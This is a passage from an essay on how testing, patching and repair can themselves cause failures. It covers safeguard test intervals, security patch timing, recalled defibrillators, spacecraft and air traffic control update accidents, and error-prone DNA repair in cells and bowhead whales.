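If tests never find such faults, they accumulate. With the same numbers and a test every 52 days, the chance that such a fault has disabled the safeguard reaches 19% after ten years and 50% after about 33 years. Testing more often increases this chance.

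The operator then needs another way to remove the faults, such as a full-scale trial or a complete overhaul. If one takes place every ten years and finds every fault, testing every 52 days gives about 0.0011 accidents a year, more than six times the original figure. The best interval is now about seven months, which still gives about 0.00055 accidents a year. A test that could detect the faults it causes would help far more than adjusting the interval.

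### Steam valves at American reactors

Kim, Martorell and colleagues made a calculation of this kind for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*. They looked at valves that can close off the steam pipes of a boiling water reactor, and assumed that most plants test them every 91 days. Roughly one test in 150 led to an unplanned reactor shutdown, which puts demands on the plant's safeguards and operators even though it is not itself an accident.

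Kim and colleagues estimated that, with 91 days between tests, hidden valve faults would contribute about 5.2 cases of core damage per ten million reactor-years, and shutdowns caused by the tests would contribute about 1.8. The two contributions would be equal with 54 days between tests. One plant was testing its valves every two weeks. On the same assumptions, that is about twice as risky as testing every 54 days.

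They concluded that plants could safely test less often than every 91 days. Their figures only partly support this. Lengthening the interval to 150 days would raise the combined risk by 38%, and shortening it to 54 days would cut it by about 13%. But the 38% increase amounts to less than three cases of core damage per ten million reactor-years, so the reduction in work could well justify it. The calculation for the valves also omits wear and time out of service, both of which favour a longer interval.

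Kim and colleagues advise against using such a curve to make an interval much more than twice as long. The formula treats the chance of an error per test as fixed, but that chance may rise as tests become less frequent, because staff who rarely perform a test are likely to make more mistakes in it.

### When to install a security patch

An administrator has to decide how long to wait before installing a security patch, an update that closes a hole attackers could use. A faulty patch can break a working computer. Waiting reduces that risk, because other people may discover the fault first, but it gives attackers more time to use the hole.

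Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, suggest installing a patch as soon as

p_fail × (cost of a bad patch) + (cost of installing) ≤ p_breach × (cost of a break-in)

Here p_fail, the chance that the patch has a fault nobody has noticed yet, falls over time, while p_breach, the chance of a break-in without the patch, rises.

To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 security holes from 1999 to 2001. Software makers had issued patches for 112 of them, and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Three of the replacements were faulty too. Half of the 20 problems were discovered within 17.5 days, but the slowest took 500 days. New problems became noticeably rarer after about 10 days and again after about 30, so they proposed those as good times to install a patch.

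Their rule is to patch when the risk of a bad patch equals the risk of a break-in, but the total risk isn't necessarily lowest then. In the formula for test intervals, the total is lowest when the two risks are equal, but only because one is proportional to T and the other to 1/T. In general, waiting another day is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of a bad patch by more than it increases the risk of a break-in.

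On Beattie and colleagues' figures, an administrator who waited 17.5 days would have avoided about 10 bad patches out of 112, or 9%. If a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch, waiting that long is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during the wait is below 0.9%. An isolated office computer might meet that condition, but a public web server probably wouldn't, because in an experiment they cite, deliberately vulnerable computers on the internet were sometimes broken into within a few days. They couldn't estimate the chance of a break-in in general, and say that each administrator has to measure it locally.

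The 18% may overstate the danger of patches, because revised patches had not always been harmful. One Microsoft patch was harmless for four months, until it conflicted with a later update, but the researchers counted it as bad for all six months before its revision. Shostack, one of the researchers, later put the figure from the same data at about one patch in six. Yin and colleagues found that a similar share of operating system fixes were wrong.

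The 10- and 30-day figures are much less likely to hold today, because they depend on how fast users notice faults and how fast attackers work. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty 2024 update so quickly that a two-hour delay would have been enough to avoid it. But a fault that weakens protection without obvious symptoms could outlast a delay of many months.

Beattie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their advice to wait would be much less effective if everyone followed it, because nobody would be left to find the faults. A staged rollout avoids this problem by updating some computers first.

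### Whether to replace a recalled defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator is a standby safeguard that shocks the heart if it develops a life-threatening rhythm. Replacing the device requires surgery. When a manufacturer announces a defect that may affect a small fraction of its devices, doctors must choose between operating on patients whose devices probably work and leaving a possible fault in place.

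Gould and Krahn (2006), in *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories*, surveyed 17 Canadian hospitals that were following 2,915 patients with recalled defibrillators. Doctors had replaced the devices in 533 of these patients.

| Outcome | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication after replacement | 43 of 533 | 8.1% |
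| Complication that required another operation | 31 of 533 | 5.8% |
| Death after removal of an infected device | 2 of 533 | 0.4% |
| Malfunction from the recalled defect | 3 of 2,915 | 0.1% |

None of the three malfunctions harmed a patient, so on these figures the replacements did more damage than the defect. But the follow-up after surgery averaged less than three months, and a new device may prevent failures for years. The doctors also chose which patients to operate on, and probably favoured those who relied most on their devices. A defibrillator's failure can also go unrecognised if the patient dies suddenly and nobody examines the device.

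The complication rate may also be slightly too high. Krahn said in an interview (Elrod 2006, *Complication Rates Associated With ICD Generator Replacement*) that the study began after his hospital saw three serious infections in a month, one of them fatal. If the survey included those cases, they would have raised the rate it reported.

Two decision models compare the longer-term risks of replacing recalled defibrillators and leaving them in place. *Survival rates as a guide to implanted cardioverter-defibrillator replacement strategies* (Gula and colleagues, 2007) used the Canadian data to estimate that 60.38% of patients would survive five years with replacement and 60.66% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Replacement improved survival at seven years only if at least 1.8% of the recalled devices failed each year.

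*Management of recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (Amin et al., 2006) puts the threshold for replacing a recalled device at a failure rate of 3% for most defibrillators, but only 0.3% for pacemakers in patients who depend on them for their heartbeat. These patients need the pacemaker all the time, whereas a defibrillator may not be needed for years, so a fault in it can often be found before then.

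Rough arithmetic with invented numbers shows why the gap is so large. Suppose the operation kills one patient in 400 and the new device lasts five years. If a patient needs the defibrillator once in ten years and check-ups every three months would reveal any fault, the chance that the patient needs a faulty device before the fault is found is about 1.25%. Replacement then saves lives on balance only if more than 4% of the old devices would fail each year. For pacemakers, if one failure in five is fatal, the threshold is 0.25%.

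The threshold also depends on the surgeon. One hospital reported major complications in 1.24% of its replacements of recalled pacemakers and defibrillators, about a fifth of the Canadian rate for repeat operations, according to FDAnews' *Crucial to Informed Consent* (2006). If the death rate were also about a fifth as high, replacement there would be worthwhile at about a fifth of the failure rate.

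Evidence on newer devices, whose wires run under the skin rather than inside a vein, leads to a similar choice. *Incidence of premature battery depletion in subcutaneous cardioverter-defibrillator patients* reports that about 3.5% of the devices covered by a battery warning ran down early over 49 months, a little under 1% a year. That is below the threshold in Gula and colleagues' model, though they built it for older devices.

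The operation may carry less risk for these patients too. *Device-Related Complications in Transvenous Versus Subcutaneous Defibrillator Therapy During Long-Term Follow-Up*, a report on a clinical trial, counted four complications directly after 199 replacements of such devices. Most of the replacements were for batteries that had run down normally. In three of the four complications, the new device failed a test of whether it could stop a dangerous heart rhythm. Without that test, the patients would have gone home with a latent fault.

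### Waiting for warning signs

Doctors can replace some recalled devices and leave the rest in place. Medtronic's *Potential for Shortened RRT-to-EOS in Subset of ICDs and CRT-Ds*, which covers a battery defect in some of its defibrillators, advises against preventive replacement but recommends prompt replacement if a device unexpectedly signals that its battery is low. This is condition-based maintenance, in which people intervene when equipment shows signs of trouble rather than on a fixed date.

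Condition-based maintenance greatly reduces how many healthy items people disturb. If ten of 1,000 devices are failing, and each replacement has a 1% chance of introducing a new fault, replacing all 1,000 would remove the ten faults but introduce about ten more. A monitor that detects 95% of failing devices and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones would lead to about 59 replacements. Most of these would be unnecessary, but only about one faulty device would remain, counting both missed faults and new ones.

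The method works only if the warning comes early enough. If a fault shows signs for six months before the failure, and each inspection has an independent 90% chance of detecting them, then inspecting every three months misses about 1% of faults. Inspecting once a year misses 55%, mostly because half of the faults develop and cause a failure between inspections. Medtronic's defect shortened the time between the low-battery signal and a dead battery, which weakened the warning that the company's advice relies on. Some faults, such as a valve left closed, give no gradual warning and still require a test.

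Monitoring can also do harm. The chip detectors on Eastern Air Lines' engines were meant to allow condition-based maintenance, and careless checks of them nearly caused a crash. A sensor that works without anyone opening the machine avoids that risk, but it can develop latent faults, so someone has to test it occasionally.

### The missing error rates

All these calculations depend on the probability that an intervention does harm, which organisations rarely measure. Lindqvist notes that exact information on the type of repair is seldom available, so researchers often have to infer how good the repairs were from the timing of later failures.

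That timing can mislead when data from different units are pooled. Lindqvist describes Proschan's 1963 study of air-conditioning failures on Boeing 720 airliners. The individual aircraft showed no significant trend, but in the pooled data failures seemed to become less likely as time passed since the last repair, which could suggest that repairs were doing harm. Some aircraft failed more often than others and supplied most of the short gaps between failures. If half the units in a fleet fail every 100 hours on average and the other half every 1,000, the pooled failure rate drops by about 80% in the first 500 hours after a repair, even if every repair is harmless.

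Risk models for whole nuclear plants usually avoid the problem by assuming a constant hazard rate. Wortman, Kee and Nelson (2020), in *Characterizing the Probability Law on Time Until Core Damage With PRA*, argue that this underestimates the risk because it treats the plant as good as new until the accident. Their proof assumes that the hazard rate is lowest when the plant is new and falls only when maintenance succeeds, which rules out early failures that become less frequent without maintenance. It also assumes that the constant rate is that of a new plant. A rate estimated from the failure records of plants of all ages already includes some of the deterioration, and might overestimate the risk just after an overhaul.

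Rare errors are hard to measure even with good records. If n tests cause no accidents, the probability that a test causes one could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So showing directly that h is at most one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without an accident. At one test every 52 days, a single safeguard would take more than 40,000 years to reach that number. Analysts therefore have to count milder events, such as unplanned shutdowns, and estimate how often one would lead to an accident.

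Smaller mistakes are more common, but they are still hard to separate from ordinary faults. The share of tests that find a fault is about LT + e, so an operator could in principle estimate both L and e by comparing two intervals. With the numbers from the earlier example, 10,000 monthly tests would find about 113 faults and 10,000 quarterly tests about 280, but chance variation in those counts would leave e anywhere from zero to about 0.65%. Checking the safeguard again straight after each test would give a much better estimate, because hardly any new faults would have time to develop. In 10,000 such checks, staff would find about 30 faults, which would put e between roughly 0.2% and 0.4%. They could also correct each fault immediately.

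## Freezing an old control system or updating it

Operators who can't tell how often their changes do harm sometimes freeze the system. They leave its software and hardware design unchanged, although staff may still replace a broken part with an identical one.

The argument for freezing is that software doesn't wear out and any change could add bugs. Over years of use, a program's most troublesome bugs have also had time to appear, and staff have fixed them or learned to avoid them. It therefore seems safest to leave the program alone. Adams gave IBM's customers similar advice about single fixes, and this argument extends it to whole systems.

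### Where the argument breaks down

A program can stop working when its surroundings change, even if the only change is the date. NASA lost contact with its Deep Impact spacecraft in August 2013, and engineers suspect its clock was the cause. The clock counted tenths of a second from the start of 2000, and on 11 August 2013 the count became too large for the 32 bits that held it.

Long use under one set of conditions reveals only the bugs that those conditions trigger. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed faster, which made one number too large for the space the program gave it. The main unit and its backup ran the same code, so both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. Even if conditions stay the same, 50 years without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the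 failure rate is no higher than 6% a year.

Attackers also create conditions that never arose in ordinary use. In January 2003, a computer worm got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. Six months earlier, Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw that the worm exploited, but the plant had not installed it. The reactor was already shut down, and the worm couldn't affect the display's analogue backup.

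The third premise, that changes add bugs, is the best supported, as Yin and colleagues' count of wrong fixes shows. But even when the code is frozen, operators still have to change settings and stored data, and a mistake in those can be just as destructive.

### Viking 1

The case for freezing a control system should be strongest for spacecraft, because nobody can visit one to undo a bad update. Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 for a mission meant to last 90 days, according to The Planetary Society's *Viking 1 and 2, NASA's first Mars landers*. Six years later it was still sending back pictures and weather data.

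Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, a report for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes how operators lost contact with a Viking lander. One of the lander's two radio receivers had failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. The lander kept that antenna pointed at Earth using stored directions that were valid until 1994.

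By January 1982, three of the four batteries were losing capacity. Engineers reconditioned them by discharging them deeply, but in one case 80% of the gain disappeared within four months. In August, a panel of experts recommended charging the batteries less often and for less time, and discharging them further during reconditioning. Operators sent new charging instructions on 19 November, and the lander never transmitted again.

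The operators first suspected that a low-voltage switch had tripped. About a week later, they discovered that they had overwritten the antenna directions with the charging instructions. Engineers had earlier programmed the lander to transmit on its own after about two months without a command. They designed this backup for the loss of the last receiver, and it relied on the same antenna directions, so the mistake probably disabled both the normal link and the backup.

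JPL had retired the computers that once sent Viking's commands automatically, so staff entered commands by hand, at most 24 at a time and at about two minutes each. In December, three sets of commands had no effect because they lacked a required opening sequence. NASA ended the mission in March 1983, although JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that engineers would listen once more in May.

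The overwritten directions explain why the lander went silent, but nobody could confirm that they were the only problem, because commands meant to correct them also failed. If the operators had kept the old charging routine, the lander would probably have worked longer, though its batteries might not have lasted until 1994.

### Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor had operated for ten years when NASA lost it in November 2006. A review board's preliminary report, NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), gives the sequence:

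1. In September 2005, operators updated the direction in which the antenna should point in an emergency. They entered it separately in two redundant control systems, with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect.
2. A later readout of the memory revealed the mismatch. In June 2006, operators tried to correct it, but sent the data to the wrong memory address. This disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the emergency antenna direction.
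3. On 2 November, a routine command drove one panel against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software treated the panel as stuck and put the spacecraft into emergency mode.
4. In that mode, one battery faced the sun and overheated. The software mistook the heat for overcharging and cut the charging short on each orbit. The other battery couldn't carry the load alone, and both ran down, probably within 12 hours.
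5. Meanwhile the antenna pointed away from Earth, so controllers could neither see the problem nor correct it.

The correction in June 2006 was unnecessary, and leaving the mismatch alone would probably have saved the spacecraft. But the antenna direction needed occasional updates, so the operators couldn't have frozen every setting. The accident also depended on a flaw in the original design that ten years of use had not exposed. According to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, the emergency routine didn't check whether the spacecraft's position was thermally safe.

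The board found that the operators had followed their procedures, which were too weak to catch the error. NASA had cut the mission's staff and budget over the years, but the board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss.

### Voyager 1

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, would no longer be useful if NASA had frozen its software. On 14 November 2023, it stopped sending readable data, although it still received commands and otherwise worked normally. NASA (2024) traced the problem to one memory chip, which held part of the program for the computer that packages data for transmission. EEJournal reports that the fault made 256 words of memory unusable, and that engineers couldn't tell whether the chip had worn out or a cosmic ray had damaged it.

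The engineers decided to move the affected code, but no single free space in the memory was large enough to hold it. They split the code into sections, adjusted them to work together from different places, and corrected every reference to the old location. On 18 April 2024 they sent the first section, which reports on the spacecraft's health. A signal takes about 22.5 hours each way, so they learned only on 20 April that the change had worked. They then moved the rest of the code.

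The Voyager change was more complicated than either of the fatal changes at Mars, but it put less at risk. The computer's output was already unusable, and Voyager could still receive commands, so the engineers could probably have tried again if the first attempt had failed. At Mars, the mistaken data cut the link that engineers needed to correct it, so they could not undo an ordinary mistake.

Voyager's operating conditions also keep changing, because its power supply loses about 4 watts a year. In 2026, engineers switched off three devices and turned on three that use less power. They had to make all three swaps at once to keep the spacecraft warm enough. Unlike most operators, they had a second spacecraft on which to try the change first. They made the swaps on Voyager 2 and then, about six weeks later, on Voyager 1, according to JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications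 Pause*.

### Nuclear command and air traffic control

The best-known frozen system on the ground is probably the one that can carry a president's order to launch American nuclear missiles. It became fully operational in 1968 and stored data on 8-inch floppy disks until June 2019, when the Air Force replaced them with solid-state storage, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. The system kept its 1970s IBM computer, according to PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks*.

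An officer responsible for the system told reporters that its age protected it, saying "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address" (The Washington Times, 2019). That is a good reason to keep the system off the internet, but a new computer could be just as isolated. The system's long service record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the system has never had to carry a real launch order.

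American air traffic control has old equipment mainly because replacing it has been difficult. The FAA has been trying since the 1980s, according to *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. In 2024, GAO found that more than three-quarters of the FAA's 138 air traffic control systems were unsustainable or potentially unsustainable. By May 2026, the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper wires with fibre optic cable. In April, the transport secretary compared the agency's software to Windows 95, and officials said 17 control towers had switched from paper to electronic flight strips, according to AVweb's *ATC Summit Features AI Push, Flags Modernization Funding Gap* (2026).

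On 13 November 2026, a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. The FAA said its old equipment had become unstable after the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Air-Traffic Outage Exposes Risks in FAA Modernization* (2026). Skinner (2026), in *FAA Upgrade Called 'Absolute Failure' During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing*, reports concern that future upgrades could cause similar disruption. Whether the outage is evidence against freezing the old system or against updating it depends partly on what sent the connection attempts, which the FAA's figure doesn't show.

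An earlier stoppage, in January 2023, resembled the loss of Mars Global Surveyor. Contractors accidentally deleted files while trying to make the FAA's main database of notices to pilots match its backup.

The replacement programme carries its own risks. GAO found that the FAA had 11,389 separate project schedules but no overall schedule, so different project teams plan installations at the same sites, generally without coordinating them to limit disruption to controllers. The FAA aims to finish the first phase, which covers mostly equipment, by December 2028, but has no date for the second, which will replace the software that tracks aircraft.

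### Nuclear plants and a British bank

Many nuclear plants still use analogue controls from the 1970s and 1980s. In 2011, Oconee in South Carolina became the first American plant to convert a reactor to a fully digital protection system. Digital equipment can check itself and doesn't drift out of adjustment as analogue circuits do, but every copy of its software may contain the same bug.

Replacing analogue devices with more reliable digital ones can therefore make a safeguard less reliable. Suppose each of two analogue copies is unavailable 1% of the time, and 5% of that unavailability comes from causes that affect both. On the beta-factor model, both are unavailable together about 0.06% of the time. If two digital copies are each unavailable only 0.2% of the time, but half of that comes from shared software, the joint figure is 0.10%. Since the 1990s, the NRC has required plants to assess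 the risk of shared software failures and generally to provide a different means of doing any safety job that such a failure could disable.

Connections between old and new equipment can also cause trouble. In 2008, an engineer updated the software on a business computer at the Hatch plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data in the control system. The missing data registered as a drop in cooling water, so the plant's safeguards shut the reactor down. The shutdown was safe, but nobody had intended the update to affect the reactor.

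The British bank TSB shows the danger of changing everything at once. It had been using the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, and in April 2018 it moved about 5 million customers to a new platform over one weekend. The customers' data arrived intact, but the platform didn't work properly. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts, and the bank didn't return to normal until December. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million.

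TSB's board hired lawyers to investigate, and they criticised the decision to move nearly all customers in a single step. They also found that the new platform's operator had tested only one of its two data centres under heavy load. TSB was leaving a rented system that Lloyds continued to maintain, so the case is evidence about large migrations more than about long freezes. But an owner who freezes a system for decades may eventually have to make a similar move.

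### Why a long freeze makes the next update harder

An owner who skips ten yearly updates avoids ten chances for an update to go wrong. But the eventual changeover is larger, and by then fewer people understand the old system or have recent practice in changing it. Some of the old program's functions may be undocumented, so the replacement can leave out one that nobody knew was important. AI tools may make old code easier to rewrite, but somebody still has to know what the code should do.

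Whether the long freeze pays depends on how fast the risk of the changeover grows. If changes mostly fail one by one, the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number skipped. If they clash with each other, it can grow much faster, because ten changes can form 45 pairs and 100 changes can form 4,950. A simple formula for the risk of a changeover after T years is

a + bT²

where a is the risk of any changeover, however small, and bT² is the extra risk from the years skipped. The average risk per year is a/T + bT, which is lowest when T = √(a/b). With invented values of 1% for a and 0.04% for b, the best interval is five years.

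| Years between changeovers | Risk of each changeover | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04% | 1.04% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.40% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.50% |
| 20 | 17% | 0.85% |

In this example, changing the system every year is slightly worse than changing it every 20 years. If the extra risk grew only in proportion to T, the longest freeze would always have the lowest average. The formula leaves out attacks and breakdowns during the freeze, which are reasons to choose shorter intervals.

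### Between freezing and replacing

Isolating a frozen system means cutting its connections to other networks, which blocks most remote attackers and accidents like the one at Hatch. But people still have to move data in and out. The Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that was not connected to the internet, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB drive. At Davis-Besse, the worm came in through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall.

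An emulator is a program that makes a new computer imitate an obsolete one, so the old software can run without changes. The software keeps its old bugs, and the emulator may add its own. Timing is a particular danger, because the software may work only if two events occur in a certain order, which the slower old computer happened to guarantee.

Parallel running means giving the old and new systems the same inputs and comparing their outputs while the old one stays in control. This works well for a busy system. American controllers handle up to 45,000 flights a day, or about 16 million a year, so a discrepancy that affects one flight in a million should appear about 16 times a year. The FAA plans to try its new traffic management software first in high-level airspace and expand from there, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* (2026). For a standby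 safeguard that rarely has to act, engineers have to feed both versions simulated emergencies instead.

A frozen core is a small set of essential functions that nobody changes, surrounded by replaceable parts. The nuclear command system came close to this in 2019, with its old computer and new storage. The core has to be small enough to test thoroughly. If its output depends only on 20 on-off inputs, there are about a million combinations, and a machine that tries 1,000 a second can test them all in 18 minutes. With 60 inputs, the same machine would take over 36 million years.

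The core must also protect the data it relies on. Mars Global Surveyor's fault-protection software ran as programmed, but the operators had overwritten the settings it used. On Viking, the core could have included a way to receive commands and a fixed search pattern for pointing the antenna at Earth, in memory that ordinary updates couldn't change. Operators might then have been able to recover from a bad battery update. However, a mistake in the core is permanent unless somebody can replace the core, and any way of replacing it could also damage it.

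### When freezing is the better choice

Freezing works best for a small, isolated system whose surroundings hardly change. Its owner needs enough identical spares and trained people to keep it running until a planned replacement. The owner also needs to have tested it on the emergencies it is meant to handle, because years without an emergency don't show that it can handle one. Freezing also makes more sense if a bad change couldn't be undone. A public web server meets almost none of these conditions, while a simple mechanical or electronic cut-out that shuts down an overheating boiler may meet them all.

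Whether to update a system also depends on how much longer it has to run. Suppose a known flaw has a 0.5% chance of destroying a spacecraft each year, and the update that would fix it has a 2% chance of doing so. If the mission has three years left, the flaw carries a total risk of about 1.5%, so the operators should leave it alone. With ten years left, the risk is about 5%, and they should make the change. For a safeguard that has to last for centuries, even a flaw with a 0.02% annual risk would justify the same update, provided another update isn't needed soon after.

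## Error-prone DNA repair as a model of self-repair

Living things have been copying and repairing their DNA for more than three billion years, whereas no engineered safeguard has kept repairing itself for centuries. Some of the repair methods cells use often make mistakes, so cells are useful for studying how much error a self-repairing system can survive.

DNA consists of two long strands of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, A, C, G and T. An A on one strand pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G, so a cell can rebuild either strand from its partner. A human cell has about 6.4 billion of these pairs and copies them all before it divides. Damage, such as a broken strand or a chemically altered base, is structurally abnormal, so repair enzymes can often recognise it. A mutation is a change in the sequence of bases. Once both strands carry it, the DNA is chemically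 normal and the cell can no longer detect the mistake.

### Damage and accurate repair

The DNA in a typical human cell is damaged about 70,000 times a day, according to the review *Balancing DNA repair to prevent ageing and cancer*. *Chemical Insights into Oxidative and Nitrative Modifications of DNA* gives the same estimate, but also a range of 10,000 to a million. It attributes three-quarters of the 70,000 to single-strand breaks. Much of the damage comes from ordinary chemistry inside the cell. Water detaches some bases, and by-products of the cell's use of oxygen alter others. Sunlight, radiation and tobacco smoke add more.

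In excision repair, enzymes cut out the damaged piece of one DNA strand and fill the gap by copying the other strand. A break through both strands is more dangerous because neither strand is intact there to copy from. The cell can repair the break accurately by copying a matching DNA molecule, usually the duplicate it makes before dividing, but it doesn't always have one.

### Repair that often goes wrong

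A cell without a matching copy can use end joining, which sticks the two broken ends back together. This is quick but often loses bases at the join.

Damage also interferes with DNA copying. The normal copying enzymes are accurate because they accept only a base that fits its partner, so they tend to stall at a damaged one. In translesion synthesis, a less selective enzyme takes over and copies past the damage. This postpones repair, because the damaged base remains.

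The table's error rates for undamaged DNA are background estimates from *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*. The other rates come from test-tube experiments, reported in *WRN and WRNIP1 ATPases impose high fidelity on translesion synthesis* for ultraviolet damage and in *Biochemical reconstitution of temozolomide-induced mutational processes* for a type of damage caused by a cancer drug.

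| What the enzyme copies | Errors per base |
|---|---|
| Undamaged DNA, before any correction | 1 in 100,000 |
| Undamaged DNA, after the enzyme proofreads its own work | 1 in 10 million |
| Undamaged DNA, after a later check for mismatched pairs | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ultraviolet damage, human translesion enzyme Pol η | 1 in 100 |
| Drug damage, Pol η | About 1 in 2 |
| Drug damage, yeast translesion enzyme Pol ζ | More than 9 in 10 |

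With both corrections, a cell makes about one lasting error each time it copies all its DNA. Translesion enzymes are many orders of magnitude less accurate, but they copy far fewer bases. Pol η is also more accurate in living cells than in test tubes, and it usually copies past ultraviolet damage without error.

Cells repair most kinds of DNA damage within minutes or hours, but some lasts for years. *Prolonged persistence of mutagenic DNA lesions in somatic cells* (Spencer Chapman, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed family trees of cells from 89 people and looked for mutation patterns suggesting that related cells had copied past the same damage more than once. In blood stem cells, such damage lasted 2.2 years on average, and about half the copies made past it were wrong. Each cell had about eight of these damaged bases at a time, but they caused 16% of all mutations in blood cells,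 compared with 14% from a much more common kind of damage.

Even excision repair can introduce mutations. Anderson, Talmane and colleagues (2024), in *Strand-resolved mutagenicity of DNA damage and repair*, gave mice a chemical that damages DNA and sequenced the liver tumours that followed. Most mutations arose when cells copied past unrepaired damage. But where both strands had damage close together, enzymes apparently cut out the damaged piece of one strand and filled the gap by copying the damaged strand opposite. These errors were a small fraction of the total, and were most common in the heavily used genes that cells repair fastest. In eight of the 371 tumours, these errors seem to have included most of the mutations that started the cancer. Anderson and colleagues say that excision repair's role still needs experimental confirmation. If excision repair did cause these errors, they were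 maintenance-induced failures.

### Why cells keep a flawed repair

If a cell can't copy its DNA past a damaged site, the stalled copying machinery can collapse and leave a break in both strands. *Modulation of DNA Damage by Epstein–Barr Virus (EBV)* calls such breaks arguably the most catastrophic kind of damage, because without accurate repair they can kill the cell or cause cancer. Most mutations, by contrast, have no noticeable effect.

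A flawed repair is therefore worth making when leaving the fault unrepaired would do more harm. Suppose stalled DNA copying would kill the cell 20% of the time. If translesion synthesis inserts the wrong base half the time, and one wrong base in 100 does serious harm, it seriously harms the cell only 0.5% of the time. Voyager 1's engineers faced a similar choice in 2024, when the computer they were changing was already producing unusable data.

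The answer also depends on what counts as harm. A body can usually replace a dead cell, but a mutant cell can start a tumour. If a tumour is a million times as bad as losing one cell, the body would do better to accept a 20% chance of the cell dying than a chance of a tumour above one in five million.

Removing an error-prone enzyme can also increase errors. People born without working Pol η are prone to skin cancer, probably because enzymes less suited to ultraviolet damage take its place.

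### How cells limit the harm

Cells mostly confine translesion enzymes to damaged sites. When copying stalls, other proteins attach a chemical tag to the ring that holds the copying enzyme on the DNA, and the tag brings in a translesion enzyme, according to *Skin Photodamage and Melanomagenesis*. Translesion enzymes tend to fall off after copying a short stretch, and the normal enzyme then resumes. In the mouse tumours, extra errors were common within about ten bases of the damage and fell to the background level by 20 bases.

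This confinement matters because Pol η is about 80 times less accurate than a normal copying enzyme even on undamaged DNA, according to *Nontraditional Roles of DNA Polymerase Eta Support Genome Duplication and Stability*. The normal enzymes leave about 1,300 errors in a full copy of a human cell's DNA before the check for mismatched pairs. At 80 times that rate, Pol η would leave about 100,000.

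Cells also have checkpoints, where proteins that detect damage stop the cell from copying its DNA or dividing until it has made repairs. If the damage is too severe, the cell may stop dividing permanently or kill itself. Cell death discards the unit instead of repairing it, like throwing out a smoke alarm that might be faulty. This prevents a bad repair from spreading, but it works only where the body has spare cells, and most nerve cells have to last a lifetime.

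### The bowhead whale

Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years and weigh over 80 tonnes. They have far more cells than people do, and more time for those cells to mutate, yet they don't have unusually high rates of cancer. Elephants seem to avoid cancer partly by killing damaged cells more readily. *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale* (Firsanov, Zacher et al., 2025) reports that bowheads may rely on better DNA repair instead.

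Whale fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, needed four genetic changes to become cancerous, compared with five for human fibroblasts. The researchers had expected whale cells to need more changes than human cells. But tumours grown from the whale cells contained fewer new mutations than tumours grown from human or mouse cells.

More accurate repair can make up for a missing layer of protection. If cancer requires five independent mutations, each with a probability of one in 1,000, the chance of getting all five is one in 10¹⁵. An animal in which four mutations are enough to cause cancer has the same risk if each mutation is about 5.6 times less likely.

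To test the accuracy of repair, the researchers cut the same gene in whale, human, cow and mouse cells and sequenced the result. Deletions were the most common outcome in human, cow and mouse cells, while whale cells had the largest share of unchanged sequences. Failed cuts could also leave sequences unchanged, but the researchers found that the tool cut about equally well in all four species.

Whale cells also contained unusually large amounts of a protein called CIRBP. When the researchers added the whale version to human cells, the cells repaired more breaks and made fewer errors. Reducing CIRBP in whale cells had the opposite effect. Fruit flies with extra CIRBP of either the whale or the human version had a death rate about a quarter lower. The result for the whale version was only just statistically significant, and it was not corrected for the number of tests. The similar result for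 the human version fits the researchers' view that whales benefit mainly from having more of the protein.

These experiments don't show that CIRBP is why whales live so long. They used fibroblasts from a few animals, while most human cancers start in other types of cell. *DNA damage*, a 2021 review, warns that adding a single repair protein can do harm and says that comparisons between species had not firmly linked repair to lifespan. *Molecular evolution of animal aging*, by the whale study's senior researchers, cites stronger evidence from 20 rodent species, in which longer-lived species were better at repairing double-strand breaks but not at excision repair.

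### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how inaccurate copying can become before a population loses its inherited information. Suppose the fittest sequence has L bases, each with a probability μ of being wrong in a new copy, and produces σ times as many copies as its mutants do. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − μ)ᴸ, so the sequence persists only if

σ(1 − μ)ᴸ > 1, or roughly μ < ln σ / L

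If σ is 10 and the sequence has 10,000 bases, the limit is about one error in 4,300 bases. With a million bases, it is about one in 430,000. Longer sequences therefore need more accurate copying. If the error rate exceeds the limit, mutants appear faster than selection removes them, and the original sequence is lost.

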